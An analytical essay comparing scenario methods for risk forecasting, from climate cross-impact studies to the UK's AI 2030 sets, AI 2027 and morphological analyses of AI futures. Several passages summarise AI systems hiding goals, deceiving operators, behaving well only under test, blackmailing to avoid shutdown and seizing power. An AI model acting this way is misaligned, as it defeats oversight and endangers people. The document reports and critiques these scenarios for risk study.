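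Kemp-Benedict (2012), in *Telling better stories*, welcomed CIB for the next round of climate scenarios but warned that the worldviews of the people who fill in the table affect the results, and that the method's formal appearance can hide this. A group's agreed score may only record the view of the majority or of the most senior person. Weimer-Jehle accepts the general point and lists as one of CIB's limits that it studies mental models of reality, not reality itself. Most of the favourable evidence also comes from people who developed the method or chose to use it, including Schweizer, who worked on both climate studies and the paper about objectivity.

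Nobody assigned a probability to any of the combinations, so the 850 do not imply an 85 per cent chance that the two challenges will match. The count also depends on how the analysts drew up the table. Coastal population hardly interacted with the other factors, so its low, medium and high trends could each accompany much the same world. A factor like that can turn one high-scoring future into three near-copies, and treating the share of combinations as a probability would count that future three times.

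CIB may also favour extremes. In the example with education, income and population, only the best and worst worlds passed. When good conditions reinforce each other and bad conditions do the same, the test tends to reject anything in between. An AI table in which rapid progress weakens regulation and weak regulation speeds up progress would behave the same way. Weimer-Jehle calls such a result a bipolar portfolio and treats it as a problem users may meet in practice.

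The larger climate study suggests a more careful version of this objection. Most factors that bear on adaptation had medium trends in the great majority of the 1,000 combinations, so extremes did not dominate. When a table includes a middle state and experts think moderate growth goes with moderate progress elsewhere, moderate scenarios can reinforce themselves too. The test disfavours mixtures, such as a rich and well-educated society with one badly neglected danger. This is a serious limitation for studying catastrophe, since a disaster may come from the one factor that did not keep up with the rest. Kemp-Benedict recommended combining CIB with techniques that ensure a diverse set of scenarios, which would help, provided analysts look beyond the few best-scoring scenarios.

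CIB also handles upheaval poorly. A scenario passes when its trends support one another, so it describes conditions that could last. A society moving from one stable condition to another may fail the test for years, and the danger could fall in those years. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels* reports an extension that partly addresses this problem. Its analysts ran many random simulations from 2025 to 2050, each producing a sequence of scenarios, to see how well the consistent ones held up when the world departed from the experts' descriptions. The approach can show a path through an unstable period, but the analysts still have to decide which shocks to include.

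### Very high emissions

A later dispute among climate researchers over RCP8.5 is only an indirect test of whether the carbon-heavy worlds that Schweizer and Kriegler recovered were useful. RCP8.5 is the highest of four pathways that modellers adopted at about the time of the CIB study. The 8.5 is the extra heating of the Earth by 2100, in watts per square metre. The original pathway reached that level through a large population, slow technical progress and very heavy use of coal. The test is indirect because the pathway's designers did not use CIB, and because a carbon-intensive society would not necessarily produce that much heating.

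At first, events seemed to support paying more attention to scenarios with carbon-heavy growth. Coal use surged in the 2000s, especially in China, and global emissions ran near the top of the SRES range. A planner who treated such growth as a marginal case in 2000 would have been poorly prepared for the following decade.

Then growth in coal use slowed, and solar and wind power became much cheaper. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that RCP8.5 was increasingly implausible and that scientists should stop presenting it as "business as usual". Under RCP8.5, coal use would have to rise roughly fivefold by the end of the century. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the pathway later that year, pointing out that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had matched it to within 1 per cent. They considered it useful for planning up to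 the middle of the century. The match is weak evidence about 2100, because different pathways lie close together in their early years.

Opinion has since moved towards the critics. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC considered the likelihood of such high emissions low, given developments in the energy sector, but it still used a pathway of this kind. The highest pathway for the next international comparison of climate models is below the old one. Its designers cite cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emissions. Some researchers still find the old pathway useful as a stress test, partly because warming could release more carbon from soils and permafrost than the models project.

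Schweizer's study of the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways gives another reason for caution. Modellers later used the fifth pathway, where mitigation is hard and adaptation is easy, for the successor to RCP8.5. CIB produced some combinations of this type, all with high population and good governance, but the researchers found no particular logic behind those shared features. They explained the combinations as worlds that did not fit into the neighbouring categories. A CIB analysis can therefore produce scenarios of a given type even when there is little explanation for that type.

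On balance, the carbon-heavy scenarios were worth recovering in 2012, because they filled a gap in a widely used set and recent emissions gave people reason to take them seriously. They were a poor guide to what would probably happen by 2100, which CIB was never meant to estimate. Hausfather and Peters objected to treating a high-end pathway as the expected future, a mistake people made in using the scenarios.

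The reversal also shows how quickly a consistency result can go out of date. Schweizer and Kriegler's scores reflected assumptions from 2000, before solar power became cheap. The same matrix would produce the same carbon-heavy worlds today, just as consistent as before, because changes in energy prices don't affect the calculation until somebody revises the scores.

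## Narrative scenarios: the UK's AI 2030 set and AI 2027

Most published AI scenarios are stories, usually written using some version of intuitive logics. Two prominent examples were written in very different ways. British officials consulted more than 70 experts and wrote five short scenarios for 2030. A small American team wrote *AI 2027*, a single story that moves forward a few months at a time until it splits into two endings. In both, people may be losing control of advanced AI, but the British scenarios stop short of the disaster that *AI 2027* describes in detail.

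### Intuitive logics, stage by stage

Wright, Bradfield and Cairns, in *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method*, divide the standard process into eight stages:

1. The organisers define the issue and decide how far ahead to look.
2. Participants write down driving forces, first alone and then as a group. One exercise numbered its sticky notes to at least 124.
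3. The group gathers related forces into clusters and names them. Interest rates, zoning rules and developers' interest in the inner city might all go under "level of growth in inner city housing".
4. For each cluster, the group defines two outcomes that are extreme but still highly plausible.
5. The group ranks the clusters by impact and by predictability, then picks the two that combine high impact with low predictability.
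6. The extreme outcomes of those two become the ends of the axes in a 2x2 matrix.
7. The group sketches the four worlds in the corners.
8. Sub-groups write a story for each world, with key events, their order and the reasons for them.

A danger can drop out at almost any of these stages. Suppose one participant worries that an AI system will hide its real aims from its developers. If the organisers chose a five-year horizon and the group expects such systems in ten years, the idea is left out. If it gets onto a sticky note, the group may put it in a cluster called "safety", along with biased outputs and software faults. The bad extreme for that cluster has to be highly plausible, so people who find hidden aims far-fetched will choose something milder, such as frequent malfunctions. If two other clusters are chosen over "safety" at stage five, none of the four stories has to mention it.

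A group with five strong candidate axes at stage five can pair them in ten ways, each giving a different set of four worlds. A danger that everyone regards as certain can't be an axis. It should appear as background in every story, but writers can easily neglect it there.

Another weakness Wright and colleagues find is that writers reason forward from causes to effects, which is easier, and rely on familiar causes from the past and issues already in the news, so their stories are plausible but not very surprising. As a remedy, they describe the "backwards logic" method that Wright and Goodwin proposed in 2009. Participants start from an organisation's objectives, imagine extreme failure to meet them and work back to possible causes. They then ask whether the failure could be worse, and if they think not, they write down why. For example, a government whose objective was to be able to switch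 off any AI system it relies on would have to consider how it might lose that ability.

### How the UK chose five futures

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) prepared the *AI 2030 Scenarios* quickly to inform the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and published them in April 2025. The team combined workshops with general morphological analysis (GMA), which rules out combinations containing an incompatible pair.

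The AI 2030 scenarios started from 27 uncertainties, clustered into five: capability, access to AI systems, safety, level of use and the geopolitical context. Each of the five had two extreme outcomes. For capability, these were AI systems that only respond to requests under human oversight and an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can act without human input, set its own goals and improve itself.

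GO-Science kept all five of these uncertainties, where an ordinary workshop would have picked two. With two outcomes for each, there were 32 possible combinations. The team compared every outcome with every outcome on the other axes, 40 comparisons in all, and eliminated the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent. Experts voted on the remaining 13 to help pick a final five that were diverse and interesting enough. The writers then restored some of the detail they had stripped out by scoring each future from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

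| Uncertainty | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Open access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In the first scenario, open-source developers combine several narrow systems into highly capable agents, and both accidents and attacks follow. In the second, large companies automate much office and transport work, and the public turns against them. In the third, "Wild West", there are many moderately capable systems and widespread fraud. In the fourth, "Knife's Edge", a large company releases what it calls AGI, and most people are content until researchers begin to doubt the safety checks. In the fifth, progress slows and investors turn to fusion energy and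 quantum computing.

Of the five futures, the two with open access score 1 and 2 for safety, while the three with tightly controlled access score 4 or 5. Yet the experts had judged that high capability fits most naturally with controlled access, weak safety and low global cooperation. None of the five futures has all four features. The set therefore has no future in which a large company builds a very powerful system, keeps it under its own control and fails to make it safe, whether the compatibility check or the vote removed it. An official who tested policies against these five alone could easily conclude that open-source release was the main source of danger.

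### Which catastrophes appear

Several routes to catastrophe appear in the 2023 set. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", attackers hit infrastructure and public services, and intelligence agencies learn that terrorists are using the new tools to develop biological weapons, though no such attack has succeeded by 2030. By the end of "Knife's Edge", evaluators still cannot tell whether the AGI behaves well only because it recognises a test, and some researchers fear that it could rewrite its own code and become uncontrollably powerful.

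GO-Science judged the more extreme events possible but unlikely by 2030, so it put them in a separate list of "wildcards". These include a superintelligence that outperforms every human at every task, the theft of a leading company's models, and states becoming beholden to technology companies. Policymakers could use the wildcards as shocks to test their plans, but a department that used only the five main scenarios would never have to plan for them.

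GO-Science excluded good futures for a different reason. It wanted officials to test new policies against the scenarios, so it left out any new action by the UK government. Most of the experts thought government would have to act for AI to go well, and the team deliberately excluded largely benign futures. The fact that all five scenarios are troubling is therefore not evidence that AI will probably go badly. Leaving out new government action also excluded any danger that begins with a new UK policy, such as a badly designed regulation.

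This choice may have affected the public's reaction too. A research company showed the scenarios to 32 people in three places. The participants found risks easier to imagine than opportunities and preferred the future in which AI disappoints. GO-Science acknowledges that the design of the scenarios probably contributed to this reaction, though participants had expressed more concern than excitement before they saw them.

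### The same method three years later

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced the 2023 set in June 2026, using what the team says is the same methodology. The new team added worker displacement as a sixth uncertainty and renamed safety "security". The most important change was the addition of a scenario called "Take-Off", in which an American AI system has acquired hidden goals during training, deceives its operators and controls critical systems, while a race with China leads people to dismiss the warnings. The scenario scores 5 for capability and 1 for both security and cooperation, with access restricted to a few, a combination missing from the 2023 set.

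The procedure was broadly the same, so something else probably caused the change. New evidence may have contributed. GO-Science cites experiments in which AI systems deceived people or used blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The people involved also changed, as the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, helped to produce the new set. The brief changed too, because the team now wanted a balance of risks and opportunities and added "Augmented Growth", in which AI systems are mostly secure and the economy booms. The comparison can't separate these causes, but it shows that much the same method can produce a very different list of catastrophes.

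The new low end of the capability scale shows how quickly the evidence had changed. In the 2023 scenario for slow progress, AI systems still struggled with multi-step tasks in 2030, whereas in the 2026 version they write nearly all code and outperform experts in software engineering and cybersecurity.

### The OECD's built-in worst case

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, used a simpler design for its four scenarios of AI governance, with safety and responsibility on one axis and inclusion and access on the other. In the ideal future, governments achieve both. In two "suboptimal" futures, they favour one at the expense of the other, and in the worst case they achieve neither. The OECD structured a meeting in October 2024 around delegates' discussion of the four scenarios (OECD, 2024).

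Both axes measure something desirable, so the choice of axes ranked the futures before anyone wrote a story. Some catastrophes fit this ranking badly. If a few officials used safe, obedient AI systems to take permanent control of a country, the systems would do exactly what their operators wanted, and access would be very unequal. If safety means that AI systems work as intended, this future belongs in a merely suboptimal corner, although most citizens would consider it a disaster. A wider definition of "responsibility" could move it to the worst corner, so how an axis label is defined can change how bad a threat looks.

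According to the OECD (2025), the expert group behind the scenarios had identified and prioritised more than 100 possible benefits, risks and policy imperatives. The axes reflected the main topics in the global policy debate. This made the scenarios easy for delegates to discuss, but it also tied the worst case to concerns that were already prominent.

Other teams have chosen axes on which neither end is clearly good. *Advanced AI Futures* (Wolf, 2025) describes five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, based on the pace of AI progress and on whether a few actors or many control development. A later OECD paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026), presents four possible paths for AI progress. Writers who use axes like these still have to work out which future is worst. Such projects can share experts even when their axes differ. Hamish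 Hobbs, the OECD paper's first author, also advised on the UK's 2026 set.

### How *AI 2027* was made

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, forecasts AI development. They wrote the scenario in chronological order rather than starting from axes. They began with what they expected in the first few months, asked what would probably come next, and continued until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, repeating this many times.

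To write the story, the team extrapolated trends in computing power and in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. They wrote separate forecasts of computing power, timelines, the speed of later progress, AI goals and security. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played roles such as the American president, the head of an AI company or the AI system, and collected comments from more than 100 people.

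The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses AI to speed up its own AI research. China steals one of its models in early 2027. By March, OpenBrain has a system that outperforms the best human programmers, and by September it has one that does most of the research and is secretly working towards its own goals. A leaked memo exposes the problem in October, and a small committee has to decide whether to continue.

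In the "race" ending, the committee carries on because it fears China. The AI systems gain the trust of both governments, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the company brings in outside researchers and replaces the system with one whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, though a small group holds enormous power. The team wrote the race ending first. They added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, and did not present it as a recommendation.

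This method probably favours some dangers over others, because a story needs characters and turning points, and a tabletop exercise needs players with decisions to make. A race between two governments or a plot by an AI system fits well. AI 2027 gives much less attention than GO-Science's 2023 set to terrorists using freely available models, and to a gradual loss of human influence in which no AI system plots against anyone. The team may also have considered those dangers less important. Their reasoning would be easier to separate from their method if they had written several unrelated stories from the same forecasts.

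"Take-Off" closely resembles *AI 2027*, and both include a leaked memo about the system's behaviour. GO-Science may have drawn on the earlier story, or both teams may have drawn on the same research. Either way, readers should not count the two scenarios as independent warnings.

### The dispute about dates

In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal published the best-known technical criticism, which concerned the model behind the story's dates. One version of the model assumed that each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete would take 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes 4.5 and the third about four, and any number of doublings fits within 50 months. The model therefore predicts that AI will be able to complete tasks of infinite length by a fixed date, whatever the starting point.

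The accelerating model makes the forecast much less sensitive to the AI system's starting ability. Suppose the target is a task that takes a person a working month, or about 167 hours. The model reaches the target in about 27 months starting from one-hour tasks and about 38 months starting from one-minute tasks, so a sixtyfold difference in starting task length adds only 11 months. With a constant doubling time of five months, it would add almost 30. Titotal argued that the team had given too little evidence for such a strong assumption, and that this kind of curve fitted the historical record poorly.

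Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but defended acceleration. He argued that someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings should be easier than earlier ones. That is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but not for any particular figure, such as 10 per cent.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objected that in the race ending, AI brings huge advances in medicine and other technology, yet people have almost no better defence against a biological attack. He thought defenders would use the same advances. This is a common risk in narrative scenarios, because a writer who concentrates on the attacker can easily overlook how everyone else would respond.

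The title also misled some readers. The team chose 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. The median is the date by which an event is as likely as not to have happened, and it can fall well after the most likely year if the remaining probability is spread over many later years. At the end of 2025 the team published a new model that put the full automation of coding a few years later than they had previously forecast, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. They have continued to revise their dates since.

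### The story's record by late 2026

Early in 2026 the team graded the story's claims about 2025. They estimated that progress on the measurable claims had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, but that many of the broader descriptions, such as useful but unreliable AI agents, had been largely accurate.

That grade is a poor guide to 2026. GO-Science cites figures from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on the length of software tasks that the leading models complete about half the time. That length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. Early signs suggested that tasks lasting weeks might follow. These tasks are well defined, and performance on messier work could differ, but software is also where AI advances first in the story.

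The social and political claims have had mixed results. In the story, junior programmers struggle to find work in late 2026. GO-Science found that hiring had slowed more sharply for entry-level jobs and for jobs more exposed to AI, but with little firm evidence that AI was the cause. The story also has China beginning to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026 and relying on theft to catch up. In reality, China became the leader in open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run, and GO-Science treated full nationalisation as a possibility by 2030.

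The predictions that matter most for catastrophe cannot be checked yet. AI 2027 places the superhuman programmer in March 2027 and the secretly disloyal system in September. Even if every prediction before September came true, that would only weakly support the ending, since an AI system could automate programming without acquiring hidden goals.

### What detail does to judgments of likelihood

Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as written, but it can make the story feel more likely. In the best-known demonstration of this, from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. About 85 per cent of one group of students thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They can't be right, because every feminist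 bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

Another of their experiments is closer to scenario work. In 1982 they questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by giving a reason for it.

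How often people commit the conjunction fallacy depends partly on how the question is worded. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about heart attacks in a health survey, 65 per cent of people made the error with percentages, but only 25 per cent did when asked how many out of 100 men fitted each description. Hertwig and Gigerenzer argued in 1999 that many people take "probable" to mean something like "plausible" or "typical", in which case rating Linda as more probably a feminist bank teller than a bank teller is not a mistake in reasoning. This defence is less reassuring for scenarios, because readers who confuse plausible with probable are the most likely to mistake a good story for a forecast.

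Imagining an event can also make people judge it more likely. Before the 1976 American election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues found an exception when they asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Imagining the disease made it seem more likely if its symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, but less likely if they were vague, such as an inflamed liver.

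If AI scenarios work in the same way, *AI 2027* should make readers think a hidden plot is more likely, while a clumsy description of a diffuse danger could make that danger seem less likely. Both effects would come from how easily readers can picture the story. But none of these experiments used a long, documented AI scenario, and readers who disagree with a scenario's premises may react against it, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

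### The case for concrete stories

Defenders of detailed scenarios have a good answer to part of this criticism. A vague warning that AI could escape human control is hard to refute, but readers can challenge each step of a scenario that says who builds the system, who notices the problem and why nobody stops it. Titotal could test the timeline because the team had published its model, and Buterin could point to the missing defences because the story described the attack. The AI Futures Project also invited people to write competing scenarios and offered prizes for the best.

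Scenarios with dates can also be checked against what happened. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote an earlier year-by-year story, *What 2026 Looks Like*. He anticipated the popularity of chatbots before ChatGPT existed, but expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to grow faster than they did. GO-Science's five futures are harder to grade because the team gave them no likelihoods and expects the real future to mix elements of all of them.

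These benefits depend on readers who do the checking, and most people who hear about *AI 2027* will remember the plot and never open the forecasts behind it. A planner who wants the benefits of a concrete story without it exaggerating the risk in colleagues' minds could ask them to estimate the chance of the general danger before and after reading it. If someone's estimate rises, they should be able to name the fact or argument that raised it.

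## Mapping combinations: the AI scenarios of Kilian and colleagues

GO-Science's 2023 team began with 32 combinations of outcomes and turned five of them into stories. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, began with more than 15 million combinations and ended with four scenarios. They started with general morphological analysis (GMA) because it can include far more factors than a 2x2 matrix.

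### How GMA narrows the field

Suppose a team picks three factors: who controls the most advanced AI (five states), the main danger (five states) and the pace of progress (three states). That makes 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 combinations. The team then judges whether each pair of states from different factors can both hold, which takes 25 + 15 + 15 = 55 judgments. For example, it can't be true both that anyone can run the most advanced AI and that one group seizes power through a monopoly on it. Ruling out that pair removes three combinations, one for each pace of progress, and leaves 72.

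A combination can pass all of these checks and still be impossible. For example, it might include three statements: a company lets only its own staff use its best system, nobody steals or leaks the system, and outside attackers use it. The first two are compatible. The first and third are compatible if the attackers stole the system, and the second and third if the company sold access to the public. But the three can't all be true at once. Someone has to read the surviving combinations one by one to catch this, which is practical for 72 combinations but not for millions.

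Looking only at pairs can also miss a danger. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with advanced logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to other systems. It could plan a sophisticated attack with all three, but not with only two of them.

### The table and the survey

Kilian and colleagues chose 14 factors. Six concern the technology, such as how capable AI becomes, how suddenly and how soon. Three cover competition and the main types of risk, and five cover safety techniques, governance and who develops advanced AI first. Four of the factors have four states and ten have three, so the number of combinations is 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544. (The paper gives the number of states as 47, but its table lists 46, and the multiplication also uses 46.)

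To get ratings of the states, they approached research groups on AI risk, AI companies, machine learning researchers, and analysts of emerging technology in defence and intelligence. They also recruited on AI alignment forums and at conferences on existential risk. They received 79 surveys on how likely each state was and 42 on its impact on society and security, where a higher score meant more disruption. Participants who rated their own knowledge as only basic gave much more scattered answers.

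| Factor | State | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Many interacting AI systems | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Capability | Human-level general AI (AGI) | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Spread | Leading companies in several countries | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Spread | One laboratory or government programme | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Transition | Sudden leap to superintelligence | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Competition | AI arms race | 0.67 | 0.86 |
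| Technical risk | Misaligned goals | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Technical risk | Influence-seeking by AI | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Region | United States or Western Europe | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Region | Asia-Pacific | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The likelihood scores are not probabilities, since those for advanced AI arriving in under 20 years (0.42), in 20 to 40 years (0.66) and in over 40 years (0.43) add up to 1.51. The impact scores are even harder to interpret. *AI Alternative Futures*, the project's online call for participants, told people to rank states from best to worst even where the order was unclear, and said the output would make sense. Its author, a graduate student running a first survey, later called it "rather ambiguous" in a comment. Respondents also gave a lower impact score to a network of AI systems that reaches superhuman ability (0.32) than to AI that barely improves (0.41), an odd result that supports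 the student's comment.

### From 15 million combinations to four

The call for participants described the study as GMA, but Koessler and Schuett list the published version as an application of cross-impact analysis. The study uses a table of factors, as GMA does, but does little of what is distinctive about either method.

The central step in GMA is judging which states can coexist. Kilian and colleagues report that they removed inconsistent pairs, but their example is of duplicates, such as a state paired with itself. This left 1,120 pairs. Since the 46 states can form only 981 pairs from different factors, that total probably includes some pairs twice.

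Kilian and colleagues told respondents to rate each state independently, then calculated correlations between the ratings. Two ratings can be correlated because some respondents are more pessimistic than others, even if neither development causes the other. For cross-impact analysis, the researchers would have needed to ask how one development affects another.

To build the scenarios, Kilian and colleagues then averaged the two likelihood scores and the two impact scores for each pair of states. For example, AGI and a competitive race to develop it had likelihoods of 0.51 and 0.55, which average to 0.53. If these were probabilities, the chance of both happening could not exceed 0.51, and it would be only 0.28 if the two were independent. The k-means algorithm then sorted the pairs into groups with similar scores. The user sets the number of groups, and Kilian and colleagues chose four. They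 matched each state to a group and wrote a story for each group.

| Scenario | Progress | Advanced AI arrives | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Slow, with widely available AI | After more than 40 years | Misuse, especially cyber-attacks |
| Accelerating Change | Competitive, among several blocs | In 20 to 40 years | Technology outpaces institutions |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Unexpected, through networks of AI systems | In 20 to 40 years | Misaligned goals and runaway networks |
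| Emergence | Sudden, in one secretive programme | Within 20 years | Power-seeking and system failures |

Nobody checked the 15 million full combinations. Because the algorithm grouped states by score, the four scenarios range roughly from mild to severe. Accelerating Change has a less obvious mixture of fairly good safety standards and fierce competition, but most of the alarming states ended up together in Emergence, including development in Asia. Respondents thought the West much more likely to develop advanced AI first, but they rated development in Asia as more disruptive, so the sudden leap in Emergence happens there. None of the four scenarios has a sudden leap at an American company, much like the plot of *AI 2027*, although it is one of the 15 million combinations. If the panel had been recruited in China, the catastrophe might well have been set in the United States.

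The choice of factors had an even stronger effect on alignment. The factor for technical risk has three states: misaligned goals, power-seeking, and a hidden misalignment that developers can't detect. Every combination must include one of them, so all 15 million futures contain an alignment problem. Yet the state in which misuse is the dominant risk describes a world where alignment is "under control". Taken literally, that contradicts misaligned goals and arguably the other two states. A strict GMA check could therefore have removed the Balancing Act scenario and all of the roughly five million futures dominated by misuse.

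### The findings and later evidence

Kilian and colleagues drew three main conclusions. Respondents doubted the older picture of a single powerful AI agent, as their low scores for a sudden leap and for development in one laboratory suggest. They found a world of many interacting AI systems more plausible. They also worried about alignment failure and AI systems seeking influence, which they rated far more likely than the researchers had expected.

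The respondents' doubt about the single-agent scenario is perhaps the most informative finding, because many of them came from communities where that scenario had been standard. Their worry about alignment is less surprising, since some were recruited on alignment forums. The study had no comparison group, such as bank regulators or epidemiologists, so it can't show how much of that worry came from the choice of respondents.

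Kilian and colleagues posted the paper in early November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and published it in the journal *Futures* in August 2023. The most popular timeline put advanced AI between about 2042 and 2062. That looks late now that GO-Science's slowest scenario for 2030 has AI systems writing nearly all code. The concern about influence-seeking has held up better, given the experiments on deception and blackmail that GO-Science cites.

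Experts still disagree about where such behaviour might lead. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes an international assessment, according to which some experts consider a loss of control within the next several years implausible and others consider it likely. A later survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked about the severity of harm up to 2030. According to the summary in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts expected dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weaponisation to be the most severe risks. The concern about competitive dynamics fits well with the high impact score given to an arms race in 2022. The 2022 table covers weaponisation less well, because it mentions military AI but has no state for biological weapons.

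### Two later attempts at coverage

Other researchers have since tried to search for AI dangers systematically without combining variables into whole future scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues start from the AI system. They list about 60 "aspects" under four headings: what the system can do, what specialist knowledge it has, what it has access to, and what it could affect (individuals, society and the natural world).

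Assessors take one aspect at a time and ask what harm it could make possible if it rose to its highest plausible level while the others stayed the same. They consider both harm from success, where the system does something unwanted very well, and harm from failure, where it does something wanted badly. They trace each danger step by step from the system to the people harmed, and can also work backwards from the harm. More thorough assessments also examine pairs of aspects. Sixty aspects make 1,770 pairs, which take a lot of work to examine, but the 34,220 groups of three are too many. For larger groups, assessors therefore rely on lists of known threats and ideas from experts, so they find an attack that needs reasoning, knowledge and access together only if someone thinks of it.

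Chin's seven dimensions describe threats rather than systems. Six have two values each, such as intentional or unintentional, and the seventh distinguishes harm caused by humans, by AI or by both. Together they allow 192 possible profiles, but Chin used the dimensions to describe six risks already known from the literature. Classifying a threat also takes judgment. Chin classes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as harming mainly those directly involved, which is hard to reconcile with an engineered pandemic.

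Neither paper clearly identifies a threat that narrative work had missed. The nearest candidate is an example from Wisakanto and colleagues, in which an AI-optimised microbe, designed to help farmers, outcompetes native organisms and disrupts the nutrients that ecosystems depend on. Changing "intentional" to "unintentional" in the biological attack profile from Chin's grid could lead to a similar idea. The narrative scenarios from Britain and the AI Futures Project concentrate on deliberate biological attacks, so an accident of this kind would add to them.

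It is weak evidence for the method, though, because people worried about engineered organisms escaping long before they worried about AI. Wisakanto and colleagues also filled in the detailed levels of their list partly from known failures, and they advise assessors to use prominent threat models when deciding which dangers to examine first. An assessor who follows that advice will probably spend most of their time on familiar threats. In a fairer test, one group would look for dangers with the list and another without it, and outside judges would decide which dangers were new. The framework's workbook was still in early user testing when the paper came out.

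### Choosing a few scenarios from many

Any method that generates thousands of futures needs a rule for choosing the few that people will read. Cross-impact balances rank combinations higher when their parts support one another, which can put several near-copies at the top. GO-Science asked experts to vote for a varied set. A computer can also select for variety. In the 14-factor table, for example, it could pick three futures with no state in common, because every factor has at least three states, but a fourth would have to repeat some.

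Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, build diversity into how they generate scenarios. An analyst describes the starting situation, the possible events, and what each event requires and changes. The analyst also chooses the "drivers", the features that distinguish one ending from another. A program then looks for every ending reachable within a fixed number of events and returns one story for each. It does not rank the stories by likelihood, so it does not favour familiar futures over strange ones.

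Because each scenario is a sequence, the rules can apply to the whole of it. In an example based on the 1973 oil crisis, an embargo requires the oil producers to act together. The program rejects any scenario in which the producers split while their embargo continues, even if they were united when they imposed it. This avoids the weakness of checking states only in pairs, but only if the analyst has thought of the rule.

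The main test used six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021. They form 15 pairs, each either at war or not, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible endings. With a limit of five events, the program reached eight of them. Five of the 15 pairs were at war in at least one of those eight endings, including all three pairs that actually went to war over the next five years. Someone choosing five pairs at random would include all three about once in 45 attempts. In a second test, on shipping, the program's scenarios included the blockage of the Suez Canal in March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea from December 2023, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024.

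These are good results, but Abdelwahed and colleagues published them in 2026, when they knew which wars had happened. Hindsight could have affected their choice of countries and events even though the starting data came from 2021. Anyone who followed the news in 2020 would also have done better than chance. Using the program now to list wars for 2031 would be a stronger test.

The diversity of the scenarios also depends on which drivers the analyst chooses. Suppose the only driver is whether elected governments remain in power. A coup by officials with obedient AI systems and a takeover by an AI system with hidden goals would then count as the same ending, and the program would return only one of them, even though they call for very different safeguards. Adding a driver for who holds power afterwards would separate them.

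### Threats missing from the table

The main objection to all these methods, as with the 13 factors of the climate study, is that a threat absent from the table can't appear in the results. The 15 million futures of Kilian and colleagues illustrate this. Their definition of misuse covers cyber-attacks, disinformation and surveillance, and no other state mentions biological weapons. A writer could add a biological attack to one of the four stories, but nothing in the method would prompt it. Such a large number of futures may even do harm if readers take it to mean that the researchers have considered everything.

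Defenders of GMA can reply that the omission is easy to find. The paper defines every state, so a critic can spot the gap in a few minutes and propose a new factor. Readers of a workshop's finished stories can rarely tell whether the participants considered biological weapons. Repairing the table also takes fairly little work at first. A new factor with three states would triple the number of combinations to about 45 million but add only 138 pairs to judge.

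This reply works for threats that someone outside the project has already thought of. It works much less well for dangers nobody has thought of, which a long list of categories may make harder to notice. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may anchor on the categories in front of them and neglect unconventional risks. They recommend also using incident databases and outside experts. This adds threats from beyond the table, but the search still depends on what other people have seen or imagined.

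## Carlsmith's probability chain and rival ways of dividing the problem

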